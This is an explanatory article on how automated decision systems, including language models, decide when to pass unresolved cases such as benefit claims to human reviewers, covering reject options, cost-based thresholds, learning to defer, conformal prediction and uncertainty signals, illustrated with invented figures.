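# How automated decision systems should pass unresolved cases to human reviewers

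## What is an unresolved case, and why do systems fail to decide?

An automated decision system is software that decides a case or prepares a decision for a person to make. It may follow fixed rules, apply a statistical model fitted to past cases, or use a language model, which is a program that reads and writes text. Benefit agencies use these systems on claims, hospitals use them on scans, online platforms use them on users' posts, and self-driving cars use them to steer. All of them encounter cases they cannot settle, and their operators need a way to pass those cases to a person. Research papers also call this deferring, abstaining or escalating. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the study of it to 1970. The paper formally describes a model with a reject option as one that returns either a prediction or a symbol that stands for no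 prediction. "Reject" in this literature means that the software makes no prediction, not that a claim is refused.

For federal departments in Canada, the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* counts software as an automated decision system if it assists or replaces human judgement. This can include software that uses fixed rules as well as neural networks, and programs that only recommend approving or denying a benefit to an officer who then decides. The guide excludes software that only calculates or applies a criterion the law states outright, such as a minimum age of 18. That boundary matters less for the study of unresolved cases, since even a program that compares an age with 18 cannot decide when the date of birth is missing.

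### A claim with two incomes

In an invented example, an agency pays an allowance to anyone whose monthly income is below 1,600. A claimant's payslip shows 1,480, but the wage return the employer sent to the authorities shows 1,840 for the same month. The claimant qualifies under the payslip figure but not under the employer's, and nothing else in the file suggests which figure is correct.

A determination is the answer that a system or a person records for a case, here "eligible" or "not eligible". A case is unresolved when the system cannot support a single determination well enough to act on it. The invented claim is unresolved because each document supports a different determination. If the employer's return had read 1,510, the documents would still disagree, but both would lead to "eligible" and the system could decide. How much support a system needs before it decides should depend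 on the consequences of a wrong decision.

Software can nearly always produce some answer, so an unresolved case may not look unresolved from outside. A program that averaged the two income figures would get 1,660 and refuse the claim based on an income that appears in neither document. A system's tentative answer is the determination it would have made if forced to decide.

The reviewer is the person who receives the case and has the authority to decide it. The hand-over record is everything the system gives the reviewer about the case, including the reason for passing, which is the stated cause of the failure to decide. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a company's draft standard for recording work that people and AI systems share, treats that reason as essential. It requires the log to distinguish a deliberate refusal to decide from silence,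 a timeout, a crash or an answer given with low confidence. If the queue mixes these together, the reviewer cannot tell whether a claim is hard to decide or a server has failed.

### Passing on some cases or checking all of them

Passing unresolved cases to a person differs from having a person check every output, though people call both "a human in the loop". The Canadian guide covers both, listing systems whose decisions an officer reviews and systems that sort applications by complexity using machine-defined criteria. In the CHAP draft, a person reviews every result in "trial" mode, while in "production" mode the organisation's policy determines which results a person sees. Before either, the software runs in "shadow" mode, where its output is only recorded.

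Selective passing saves work. If an agency receives 1,000 claims and 60 are unresolved (again invented figures), its reviewers read 60 files instead of 1,000. Hendrickx and colleagues count that saving among the main benefits of a reject option. However, reviewers see only the claims that the system flags as unresolved. A person who checked every claim might catch an error in one that the software treated as easy, but under selective passing nobody looks at that claim.

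### Reasons for failing to decide

The most ordinary reason is *missing input*. A claimant has sent payslips for January and February but not for March, and the agency can resolve the case by asking for the March payslip. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) points out that better training will not remove such failures, because they arise when a particular person supplies too little information. For example, the question of when the first Harry Potter film came out has no single answer until the asker names a country. The paper cites a finding that 56% of the test questions in a well-known collection of Google queries are similarly ambiguous. It adds that the person asked may not have the missing fact, in which case the system has to look elsewhere or pass the case on.

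With *unreadable input*, by contrast, the evidence exists but the system can't read it. For example, a claimant might send a photo of a payslip with a fold across the amount. A clearer copy would settle the case, and sometimes a human reviewer could settle it by looking at the original photo. A letter asking for "proof of income" would waste the agency's time and the claimant's, because the claimant has already sent it.

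With *conflicting sources*, as in the invented claim, the system has every document it requested. A second copy of the payslip would not help resolve the conflict, but independent evidence would, such as a bank statement showing what the employer paid or a telephone call to the employer.

A *borderline score* arises when a statistical model gives a case a score near the middle. Suppose another allowance goes to people too ill to work, and a model estimates from a complete and consistent medical file that an applicant has a 52% chance of being eligible. Hendrickx and colleagues call declining to decide such a case ambiguity rejection. They attribute it either to cases with identical recorded features but different outcomes, or to a type of model too simple for the true pattern. More training data fixes neither problem. The usual remedy is a reviewer's judgement, but if the file does not separate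 the eligible from the ineligible, a reviewer who reads the same file is guessing too. Reviewers help only if they can see something the model cannot use, can obtain more evidence, or have the authority to judge a close call. An undisputed income of 1,599 is not borderline, because the rule settles it.

The system may also face *a case unlike its training data*. For example, an agency whose past files contain only monthly salaries may receive a claim from a deckhand who is paid a share of each voyage's catch. Declining to decide such a case is called novelty rejection. Hendrickx and colleagues list several ways in which novel cases arise: no training set covers every situation, sensors break, conditions change after the data is collected, and some people construct inputs to mislead the software. A reviewer can judge the deckhand's claim now, and the agency can retrain the model later, once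 it has collected enough similar claims.

Novel cases are hard to catch because they do not reliably receive low confidence scores. A common rule, described in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), is to decline to predict when the model's highest probability for any answer falls below a set threshold. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) reproduces two photographs that an image classifier got wrong, labelling one "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty and the other "stone wall" with 88%. With a threshold of 80%, a system would have accepted both wrong labels instead of sending the photographs to a reviewer.

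Sometimes the facts are agreed but *the rule does not settle the case*. For example, an employer pays in March for work done in January, and the regulation refers only to "monthly income". More documents will not resolve this. Someone with the authority to interpret the regulation has to decide which month counts, and the system can then apply that decision to every later claim of the same kind. Sending such claims to reviewers one by one is a poor use of their time, and two reviewers may interpret the rule differently.

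Last, a case may involve no doubt but need a decision *outside the system's authority*. For example, a claim may plainly qualify for a payment backdated by more than six months, but regulations allow only an officer to approve it. Shahid and colleagues describe a customer-service case in which software proposes a goodwill credit above its limit. A reviewer changes the amount, but the new amount exceeds the reviewer's own limit, so it goes to a second person.

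The CHAP draft lists insufficient evidence, policy conflict and authority boundary as example categories for declaring an abstention. These are a start, but "insufficient evidence" would cover a payslip that is missing, illegible or contradicted, and each calls for a different next step. One reason can also be mistaken for another. Given the two incomes in the invented claim, a statistical model might estimate a 50% chance of eligibility. A reviewer would take this for a borderline score, when the problem is a conflict that one phone call could resolve.

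### Uncertainty in the case and uncertainty in the model

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty that may lead to a probability of 50%. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the thing being predicted, while epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model or its user has not learned. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". A person who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure of both answers, but a dictionary would settle only the question about the word. They concede that the difference may not matter to an agent who must answer at once. It begins to matter when the agent can refuse, wait or look something up, as any system that can pass a case on is able to do.

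A widely used formula splits the total:

H(Y) = E[H(Y | θ)] + I(Y; θ)

Y is the outcome, and θ is whatever the system does not know, usually the right model. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals one bit for a fair coin. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty that would remain if θ were known, and it counts as aleatoric. The second term, the mutual information, is the average amount by which knowing θ would reduce uncertainty about Y, and it counts as epistemic. A coin known to be fair and the invented claim both have a probability of 50%, but the coin's uncertainty is all aleatoric. In the claim, θ is which document is correct, with even odds. Knowing θ would make the outcome certain, so the first term is zero and the whole bit is epistemic.

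Whether uncertainty counts as reducible or irreducible depends on the choice of model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two overlapping groups of cases that separate cleanly once the model receives one more feature, so that the "irreducible" uncertainty disappears. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point with a coin toss, which is more predictable to somebody who knows the coin's full physical state, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes it for models in physics. If a benefits model received only payslips, some claimants with low pay would turn out to be ineligible, apparently at random. If it also received employers' returns, discrepancies between the two records would explain part of that randomness.

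Whether uncertainty is reducible also depends on what the system is allowed to do. Kirchhof and colleagues observe that a chatbot's uncertainty looks irreducible at any fixed point in a conversation, but reducible once it can ask a follow-up question. Whether the doubt about the invented claim is reducible therefore depends partly on whether anyone is allowed to call the employer.

Researchers also disagree on the definitions. Kirchhof and colleagues consider a model that has narrowed its belief to two possibilities, one making the outcome certain and the other making it impossible, as in the two-income claim. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between the remaining possibilities would call this the maximum, while those who define it by how many possibilities remain would call it close to the minimum. Others look at how much training data lay near the case, so their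 answer would depend on that data. In practice, measurements also barely separate the two kinds of uncertainty. In experiments that Kirchhof and colleagues cite, estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across many methods.

Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a recent proof, directly relevant to conflicting sources, that this definition can fail. In its example, all the training records come from one region and contain no information about a hidden bit, but the question is about a second region, where the answer equals that bit. A single record from the second region removes the uncertainty, while a million more from the first don't reduce it at all. Young concludes that there are three kinds of uncertainty: aleatoric uncertainty, uncertainty that more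 of the same data can reduce, and uncertainty that only data from a different source can reduce.

The invented claim is roughly this kind of case. If the agency's archive holds only files in which payslip and return agreed, a model can't learn from more files like these which document is right when they differ, whereas a bank statement would settle the matter for this claimant. Young also shows that a few informative records do not help quickly. If one file in 10,000 records an investigated conflict, a model needs about 10,000 files before it can be expected to learn much from such records. Young also proves that disagreement among separately trained copies of a model, a common measure of epistemic uncertainty, can shrink to zero while the real uncertainty stays the same, which is more worrying for anyone building a hand-over. These results concern idealised constructions, and Young's experiments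 test the same theory, so they show that the failure can happen but not how often it does in a benefits office.

"The payslip and the employer's return disagree" helps a reviewer more than the label "aleatoric" or "epistemic", because it points to the next step. Kirchhof and colleagues similarly advise designers to start from the task, such as deciding when to abstain, and use whichever estimates help. They still see a use for the two terms in training, where engineers must choose which further examples to collect.

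### Calibration

A system is calibrated if the probabilities it reports match how often the outcomes occur. If it marks 100 claims as 80% likely to be eligible and investigation later finds that 80 are, it is calibrated on those claims. If only 60 are eligible, the system is overconfident, and an agency that paid all 100 would have made 40 wrong payments instead of the 20 it expected.

Calibration is a property of groups of cases. The two misread photographs do not by themselves show that the classifier is badly calibrated, since a perfectly calibrated one errs on about 17 of every 100 images it labels with 83% certainty. A system can also be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated for a subgroup. Suppose the 100 claims came from 50 employees, of whom 48 were eligible, and 50 self-employed people, of whom 32 were. The system's 80% estimate is right for the whole group, but only 64% of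 the self-employed were eligible. Similarly, Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a patient cares how reliable a test is in her own case, not on average.

A number labelled "confidence" may not have this property. In the CHAP draft, the confidence field holds whatever value the model outputs, and Shahid and colleagues leave it to the operator to determine how reliable that value is.

### Reporting too much and too little

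Over-reporting means passing on cases or details that do not improve the reviewer's decision. Under-reporting means holding back cases or details that would have improved it. Both definitions depend on the effect on the decision, so the length of the queue or the record is not enough to diagnose either problem.

At the level of cases, the agency over-reports if it sends reviewers every claim in which the payslip and return differ by a few coins and both figures are far below 1,600. It under-reports if it averages 1,480 and 1,840 and issues a refusal. Changing the threshold for referral reduces one fault but increases the other. *Classification with Reject Option* notes that a stricter threshold leaves more cases undecided but produces fewer errors among the rest.

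Physicians in Belgium described both faults in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026). "The software will never say that it doesn't know," one radiologist said, and a recurring complaint was that AI tools give an answer even where a doctor would stay uncertain. Another radiologist expected AI to highlight probably every cancer, along with much that is not cancer. The study interviewed 11 physicians about their perceptions, seven of whom had used AI in practice, but did not measure how the tools behave.

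The same faults occur in what the system tells the reviewer about a case it passes on. A record that reproduces the claimant's whole file and flags each variant spelling of the address as a discrepancy makes the two incomes hard to find, while one that reads "eligibility uncertain, 50%" omits them. Kirchhof and colleagues describe similar errors in chatbots, which may ask so many questions that the user gives up, cover every possibility in one vague or very long answer, or fill the gap with an unstated assumption. Both faults can occur together, as when an agency sends its reviewers every claim it receives with a note that says only "please check".

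## How should a system choose which cases to pass on?

A system should pass a case on when deciding it has a higher expected loss than passing it on. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, credit this rule to Chow (1970). *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces it to Chow (1957), a study of machines that recognise characters. In that study, Chow gave a weight to each type of error, each refusal to decide and each correct recognition, and looked for the machine with the lowest expected total.

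### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that the system's preferred determination is right, and C the cost of a wrong one. Deciding then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Passing the case on costs r for the review, and because reviewers also make mistakes, with probability e, it costs a further e × C on average. The system should decide only if

(1 − p) × C < r + e × C

which rearranges to

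p > (1 − e) − r/C

In words, the threshold is the reviewer's accuracy minus the cost of a review, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error.

Suppose that an error costs an agency 500, a review costs 15, and reviewers err on 8% of the cases they receive (all figures for this agency are invented). Passing on a claim then costs an average of 15 + 0.08 × 500 = 55. If the system is 95% sure of its determination, a decision costs 25 on average, so it should decide. If it is 80% sure, a decision costs 100 on average, so it should pass the claim on. The two costs are equal when the system is 89% sure.

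If reviewers err on 20% of these cases, passing a case costs 115 and the threshold falls to 77%, from 97% for reviewers who never err. Under this rule, an agency should send fewer cases to weak reviewers, though it may be tempted to send more if it thinks of human review as a safeguard.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a more compact version, in which the system passes on a case when the most likely determination has a probability of at most 1 − c. The term c is the cost of passing on a case divided by the cost of an error, so for the agency it is 55/500, or 0.11. The paper lets c vary from case to case, which suits benefit claims because a conflict that one phone call can settle is cheaper to pass on than one that requires a home visit. When there are two possible determinations, one of them always has a probability of at least 50%, so no case is worth passing on once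 c reaches one half. The agency would reach that point if its reviewers erred on 47% of cases.

The rule applies only when the system's uncertainty can be expressed as a probability and the system has the authority to decide. If a payslip is missing, asking the claimant for it may be better than deciding the claim or passing it on.

### When one error is worse than the other

Refusing an eligible person usually does more harm than paying an ineligible one. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs 1,000, a wrongful payment costs 300, and passing still costs 55. If q is the probability that the claimant is eligible, the system has three options:

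| Action | Expected cost | Cheaper than passing when |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1,000 × q | q is below 5.5% |
| Pay | 300 × (1 − q) | q is above about 82% |
| Pass on | 55 | |

The system therefore refuses a claim when q is below 5.5%, pays when q is above about 82%, and passes the rest to a reviewer. It needs to be much surer before refusing than before paying. In the invented claim with two incomes, q is 50% if each document is equally likely to be correct. Paying would cost 150 on average and refusing would cost 500, so the claim goes to a reviewer.

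These thresholds also show why a tentative answer can mislead. A system that had to choose between paying and refusing would pay whenever q exceeded 23%, because above that point paying has the lower expected cost. If q were 30%, its tentative answer would be "eligible" even though the claimant is probably not.

A fixed passing cost of 55 is a simplification, because a reviewer's wrongful refusals also cost 1,000 and their wrongful payments 300. If reviewers err 8% of the time in either direction, passing a case costs 15 + 80q + 24(1 − q), which rises with the probability that the claimant is eligible. The system then passes cases where that probability is between about 4% and about 73%.

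### Setting thresholds without exact costs or probabilities

Few agencies can measure the harm from a wrongful refusal. Franc and colleagues note that the harm from an error and the effort of a review may be in different units, such as a family's lost rent and an hour of an officer's time. One alternative they analyse is to set the highest error rate the agency will accept among the cases the system decides, and then let the system decide as many cases as that limit allows.

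This avoids putting a price on errors, but the limit applies only to the average error rate. Suppose the agency accepts errors on 2% of decided claims, and the system has 900 claims on which it errs 1% of the time. It could also decide 50 claims on which it errs 20% of the time and stay within the limit, with 19 expected errors in 950 decisions. The cost rule would send all 50 to a reviewer, because the system's 80% chance of being right on each is below the threshold of 89%.

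Inaccurate probability estimates are a bigger difficulty. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and passed cases when it relies on such estimates, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If the agency's system is right on only 80% of the claims it marks as 90% certain, it will decide those claims at an average cost of 100 each, when passing them on would have cost 55 each.

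*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) goes further and calls exact probabilities impossible in practice. It describes a method that treats the model's output as a score and chooses two cut-offs by comparing the total cost they produce. An agency could do this by trying pairs of cut-offs on past claims whose correct outcome it knows and keeping the pair with the lowest total cost. The scores then only need to put the claims in roughly the right order. However, this kind of optimisation still requires the costs of errors, rejections and correct decisions, as *MOBA* (2019), a paper on two-class problems with unequal costs, points out.

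### Learning to defer

The 89% threshold is based on a reviewer error rate of 8% for every type of case, but a reviewer may be excellent at one type of claim and poor at another. Suppose the system's confidence is 75% on a self-employed claimant's case, and reviewers get such claims right only 70% of the time. Deciding costs 125 and passing costs 165, so the system should decide. Suppose its confidence is 90% on a claim from a salaried claimant with conflicting documents, and reviewers, who can telephone the employer, get those right 98% of the time. Deciding costs 50 and passing costs 25, so the system should pass the claim on. With a fixed threshold of 89%, it would wrongly pass on the first claim and decide the second.

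*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the term "learning to defer" for training a model to take account of the reviewer's strengths and weaknesses. In a hypothetical example, a model that detects melanoma is unreliable on tumours without pigment. If it were trained on its own, it would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Madras and colleagues prove that ordinary rejection is the special case of learning to defer in which the reviewer's expected loss is the same for every example.

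They tested the idea on records of criminal defendants, to predict reoffending, and on health insurance data. Real human decisions were hard to obtain, so they trained a second model to stand in for the human and gave it information the first model lacked. In one test they reversed 30% of the stand-in's decisions about one subgroup, such as younger defendants, which made it less accurate overall than the first model. The models that had learned to defer passed on more cases from the group where the stand-in was reliable and fewer from the other. The best combinations were more accurate than either the model or the stand-in alone. So a reviewer who is worse on average can still be worth consulting if the system knows where that reviewer is better.

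Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the rule its standard form: pass a case on when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. This is the agency's formula with a free review and an error rate that depends on the case. To train a model to follow it, they treat "defer" as one more answer beside the ordinary ones and minimise

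−log P(correct answer) − [expert was right] × log P(defer)

over past cases, where the bracket equals 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. The model always earns credit for the correct answer. It earns credit for deferring only on cases that the expert got right.

Training the model together with the rule for passing on cases matters most when the model is too simple to handle every case. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population of two groups, a model that can only separate cases with a straight line, and an expert who classifies the larger group perfectly. Training the model without regard to the expert fits one line to both groups, and that line probably suits neither. Joint training lets the model fit its line to the smaller group and pass the larger one to the expert.

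In these experiments, joint training improved accuracy modestly but sent more cases to the expert. In one test on small photographs, the simulated expert reproduced the answers of an average human annotator and was right 95.2% of the time. Joint training reached a combined accuracy of 96.3%, compared with 95.1% for a method that estimates the model's and the expert's confidence separately and compares them. But it sent about 48% of the photographs to the expert, while the other method sent about 21%. If an error cost 500 and a review cost 15, the extra reviews would cost about 417 per 100 photographs and save about 600 in errors. If a review cost more than about 22, the extra reviews would cost more than they saved.

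Combining a model with a fair expert can also produce less fair decisions than the model makes alone. In a test on offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often each decision-maker wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the model alone and 0.03 for the simulated expert, but 0.449 when the system chose between them by comparing confidence. An agency therefore has to check the combined system's errors, since it can't infer them from the separate records of the model and the expert.

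All these methods need past cases with both a reviewer's decision and the correct answer. They also let software make some final decisions, which the law may not permit. For such settings, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, instead teach people when to rely on the model. Crowd workers practised on selected questions, saw how they and the model had done, and wrote down a lesson from each one. About half of those who took the training correctly worked out where the model went wrong, and their performance improved. A person still sees every case, so this approach loses much of the saving from passing on only some cases.

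### When reviewers have limited time

The cost rule assumes that a reviewer is available for every case worth passing on. If the agency receives 1,000 claims and its reviewers can read only 60, the system has to rank them. Franc and colleagues prove that the best policy under such a limit has the same form as Chow's rule. The system sorts the cases by the expected cost of deciding them automatically and passes on the most costly until the reviewers' time runs out. If claims tie for the last places, the system chooses among them at random. If reviewers are better at some cases than others, the system should instead rank cases by how much a review is expected to save.

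Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 claims fall below the threshold of 89%, and the 60th least certain has a probability of 81%. The working threshold drops to 81%. The system now decides a claim at 85% itself, at an expected cost of 75, although a review would cost only 55. The difference is 40 for the claim at 81%, which is roughly what the agency would gain from reviewing one more case. Managers can use that figure to judge whether hiring another reviewer would pay.

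An agency that treats a limit as a quota can also pass on too many claims. When only 20 claims fall below 89%, filling the remaining 40 places means paying for reviews that cost more than they save. The agency should pass on a claim only if it meets the cost rule and there is room for it. Because claims arrive over days or weeks, the system must also estimate the cut-off from earlier claims, and a surge will make that estimate less accurate.

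Passing a case on may also make the reviewer worse at the next one. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) builds this into the rule. Its system counts the cases it has passed on during a session and considers that count together with each new case. It assumes a reviewer's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls. In one example curve, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and declines towards 70%. With the agency's costs, the threshold would start at 87%, rise to 97% and end near 67%. The system also has to account for later cases, because passing on a mildly doubtful case in the morning leaves the reviewer more tired for a difficult one in the afternoon.

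Zhang and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier methods when the same share of cases is passed on. But they used simulated reviewers, whose fatigue followed the kind of curve the method assumes. These reviewers never recover during a session, and only passed cases tire them, whereas a real benefits officer also answers letters and attends meetings.

Another way to save time is to pass on only part of a case. In the invented claim, the software may need help deciding which income is correct, but not with the claimant's identity or address. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can ask a person about a single feature of a case as well as about the final decision. In experiments on artificial data, the system passed every final decision to the simulated human when the penalty for each deferral was set too low, below about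 a twentieth of the penalty for an error. The agency's own ratio, 15 to 500, is in that range.

Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, worked out which parts of a case are worth a person's attention. They used 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and divided the reviewer's task into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and whether the evidence supports the claims. A language model scored all ten. Under a linear model, the value of asking a human about one aspect is

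(effect on the outcome)² × (variance in the human score that the AI scores do not explain)

An aspect is worth asking reviewers about only if both factors are large. The size of the disagreement between the program and the reviewers is a poor guide. If a program overestimated every claimant's income by 50, it would always disagree with the reviewers, but the agency could correct it by subtracting 50 and would learn nothing from asking them.

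Tan and colleagues then tried to predict the average score that reviewers had given each paper, on a scale of 1 to 10. When they used only the scores from one of the language models they tested, their predictions were off by about 0.70 points on average. Adding human assessments of three aspects reduced the error to 0.475, about the same as the 0.481 from human assessments of all ten. The formula nearly always chose evidence for the claims, originality and significance, so a fixed list would have done as well. Choosing the aspects with the largest predicted disagreement did clearly worse.

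The human assessments in this study were scores for each aspect that a language model had extracted from old reviews. The reviewers had reviewed the whole paper, so the result does not show that someone asked only three questions would judge as well. Tan and colleagues do not claim to save reviewers time, since reading a paper takes about as long however many questions follow. Their rule never selected ethics, which fewer than 4% of reviews discussed. They recommend that organisations name such aspects in advance and always have a person assess them. A benefits agency might do this for signs that a claimant is being coerced, which are rare but too serious to leave to a formula based on variance.

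### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction is another way to choose cases that does not require the model's probabilities to be accurate. The system produces a set of possible determinations for each case, and the set includes the correct one in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. The system decides the case itself if the set contains one determination and passes the case on if it contains more.

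An agency could build such sets as follows:

1. It takes 99 past claims whose correct determination it knows and which it did not use to train the model. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each one, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct determination. If the model gave "eligible" 70% and the claimant was eligible, the score is 0.30. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
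3. It sorts the 99 scores and finds the 90th smallest. Suppose this is 0.62.
4. For a new claim, it keeps every determination whose score would be at most 0.62, which means every determination with a probability of at least 0.38.

If the model gives a new claim 91% for "eligible" and 9% for "not eligible", only "eligible" stays in the set of possible answers, so the system decides the claim. If it gives 55% and 45%, both answers stay, so the claim goes to a reviewer.

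Using the 90th smallest calibration score as the cutoff keeps the correct determination in the set at least 90% of the time, provided the new claim comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 scores are sorted together, and in 90 of those places it is no larger than the cutoff. This holds even if the model is poorly calibrated, but a poor model produces larger scores, which lead to larger sets and more cases passed to reviewers.

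Statisticians call this 90% the coverage of the sets. (In work on the reject option, "coverage" means the share of cases that the system decides.) The 90% is an average over all claims and does not apply separately to the claims that the system passes on or to those that it decides. When there are only two possible determinations, the set for a passed claim contains both, so coverage among passed claims is 100%, but the sets don't help the reviewer choose between the two. All the sets that miss the correct determination therefore belong to decided claims. Suppose that the system passes on 300 of 1,000 claims and that 100 sets miss the correct determination. The system is then wrong on 100 of the 700 claims it decides, or about 14% rather than 10%.

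The 90% coverage target also doesn't account for the cost of errors. In this example, the system decides any claim in which one determination has a probability above 62%. If the probabilities are accurate, the system would decide a claim at 70%, with an expected error cost of 150, even though a review would cost 55. The agency could pass on more claims by setting a higher coverage target, but it would still have to work out from its costs how high to set it.

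The argument about ranks fails if the calibration cases differ from new ones. An agency may know the correct determination only for claims that somebody investigated, and those are likely to be the difficult ones, so their scores would not show how the model performs on ordinary claims. A change in the regulations would cause a similar problem, because the old scores would not reflect the model's errors under the new rules.

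### Are reviewers as reliable on passed cases?

In the cost rule, e should be the reviewers' error rate on the cases the system passes on, but agencies are more likely to know how often reviewers err in general. Suppose reviewers err on 4% of all claims but on 20% of passed ones, because the system decides the easy claims itself. If the agency uses 4%, it calculates a passing cost of 35 and a threshold of 93%, but the true cost is 115 and the right threshold is 77%. The agency then sends reviewers every claim between the two thresholds, even though it would be cheaper for the system to decide those claims.

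The difference could also be in the opposite direction. A reviewer who sees 60 claims instead of 1,000 has more time for each and may take more care. Knowing that the software could not decide may also change how the reviewer judges a case.

Most work on learning to defer treats the expert's reliability as fixed, but Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) present evidence against this in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*. In one study they cite, 197 radiologists read mammograms at workshops, and their specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly called healthy) was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. In a public collection of image labels, Mou and colleagues also found nine annotators whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session, although all nine had passed the collection's attention checks. Both findings concern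 ordinary work, so they show that reliability changes over time but not how it changes when software selects the cases.

Mou and colleagues propose a system that tracks whether the reviewer's recent decisions were right and passes on fewer cases when they were wrong. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' method, it does not assume a particular fatigue curve. It improved accuracy in tests with simulated experts whose performance declined in various patterns. In use, however, the system can check the reviewer only on cases it has passed on. If it stops passing on cases after a run of mistakes, it receives no evidence that the reviewer has recovered. A benefits agency may also learn of a wrong decision only months later, on appeal.

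The experiments on learning to defer did not measure how often people err on cases they receive because a system failed to decide them. Madras and colleagues trained a model to stand in for the human, Zhang and colleagues generated human errors from a formula, and Mozannar and Sontag used simulated experts or answers that annotators had given during ordinary labelling. Until an agency has measured its own reviewers' error rate, e, on such cases, it should treat e as a guess and calculate the threshold for several values. Raising e from 8% to 20% moves the agency's threshold by 12 percentage points, while doubling the price of a review from 15 to 30 moves it by only three.

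## Can language models tell when to hand a case over?

The cost rule requires the probability that a determination is right. A statistical model trained on past claims calculates this probability for every case, but a language model produces text, so its operator needs another way to measure uncertainty. Operators commonly use the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, the confidence it states, the agreement between its repeated answers, or the prediction of a second model trained on the first one's errors.

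### Signals of doubt

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token and picking one. If the prompt restricts the answer to a single token, such as 1 for "eligible" and 0 for "not eligible", the probability of that token can serve as a measure of confidence. The model already calculates this probability, so using it takes almost no extra computation, but the company running the model may not release it. These probabilities were unavailable for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), and every call to a cloud service returned empty fields for them in *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026). The probability can also be high for a wrong answer, and it is harder to interpret for long answers because many different wordings express the same decision.

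An agency can instead ask the model to write its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. This takes a few extra tokens and works with any model. However, *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found such numbers poorly calibrated and sensitive to the prompt's wording.

To measure agreement, the system runs the same question through the model several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often the determinations match. *Knowing When Not to Answer* used ten answers per question, which takes roughly ten times as much computation as one. This method cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. If a model averages the two incomes in the invented claim on every attempt, it will refuse the claim all ten times.

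A second model can learn from past cases which of these signals tend to accompany errors. It needs cases with known correct answers, which cost money to collect, and it may become unreliable when the cases or the rules change.

### Predicting errors in content moderation

Bachar and colleagues built a second model of this kind for deciding whether texts and videos break a platform's content rules. The language model answers 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 if the evidence is inconclusive, or 3 if the rule's definition is inconclusive, and states its confidence. The second model, a simple linear one, estimates the probability that the answer is correct from the token probabilities, the stated confidence, and whether the answer was 2 or 3. The system accepts the answer if that probability reaches a threshold and otherwise sends the case to a reviewer. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the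 lowest cost on cases they had set aside, assuming that a review costs about 64% as much as an undetected error.

A model should choose code 2 when evidence is missing or unclear, such as a missing transcript or an unclear video frame, and the case then goes to a senior reviewer. It should choose code 3 when the guidelines do not cover the example, which then goes to the people who maintain them. In a benefits agency, a missing March payslip would be a 2, while wages paid in March for work done in January would be a 3 if the guidelines did not say which month to count them in. The paper calls the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric, a term that usually means more information cannot reduce it, although someone can often supply a missing transcript. Bachar and colleagues measured how much the two codes helped to predict errors, but not how often the models chose the right one.

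The researchers tested the method on 1,680 English texts, labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. The nine language models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which newer models have since overtaken. They compared the method with three simpler measures based only on token probabilities.

On the texts, the second model separated right answers from wrong ones better than any simple measure for all seven language models tested. For GPT-4o-mini, it had a 93% chance of ranking a random correct answer above a random wrong one, compared with 84% for the best simple measure. For GPT-4o, it did almost the same as the best simple measure. On the videos, it beat the best simple measure for only three of nine models. Leaving out the token probabilities usually worsened results the most on the texts, but leaving out the stated confidence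 also raised costs by about 5% to 15%, so stated confidence can be useful even when it is badly calibrated.

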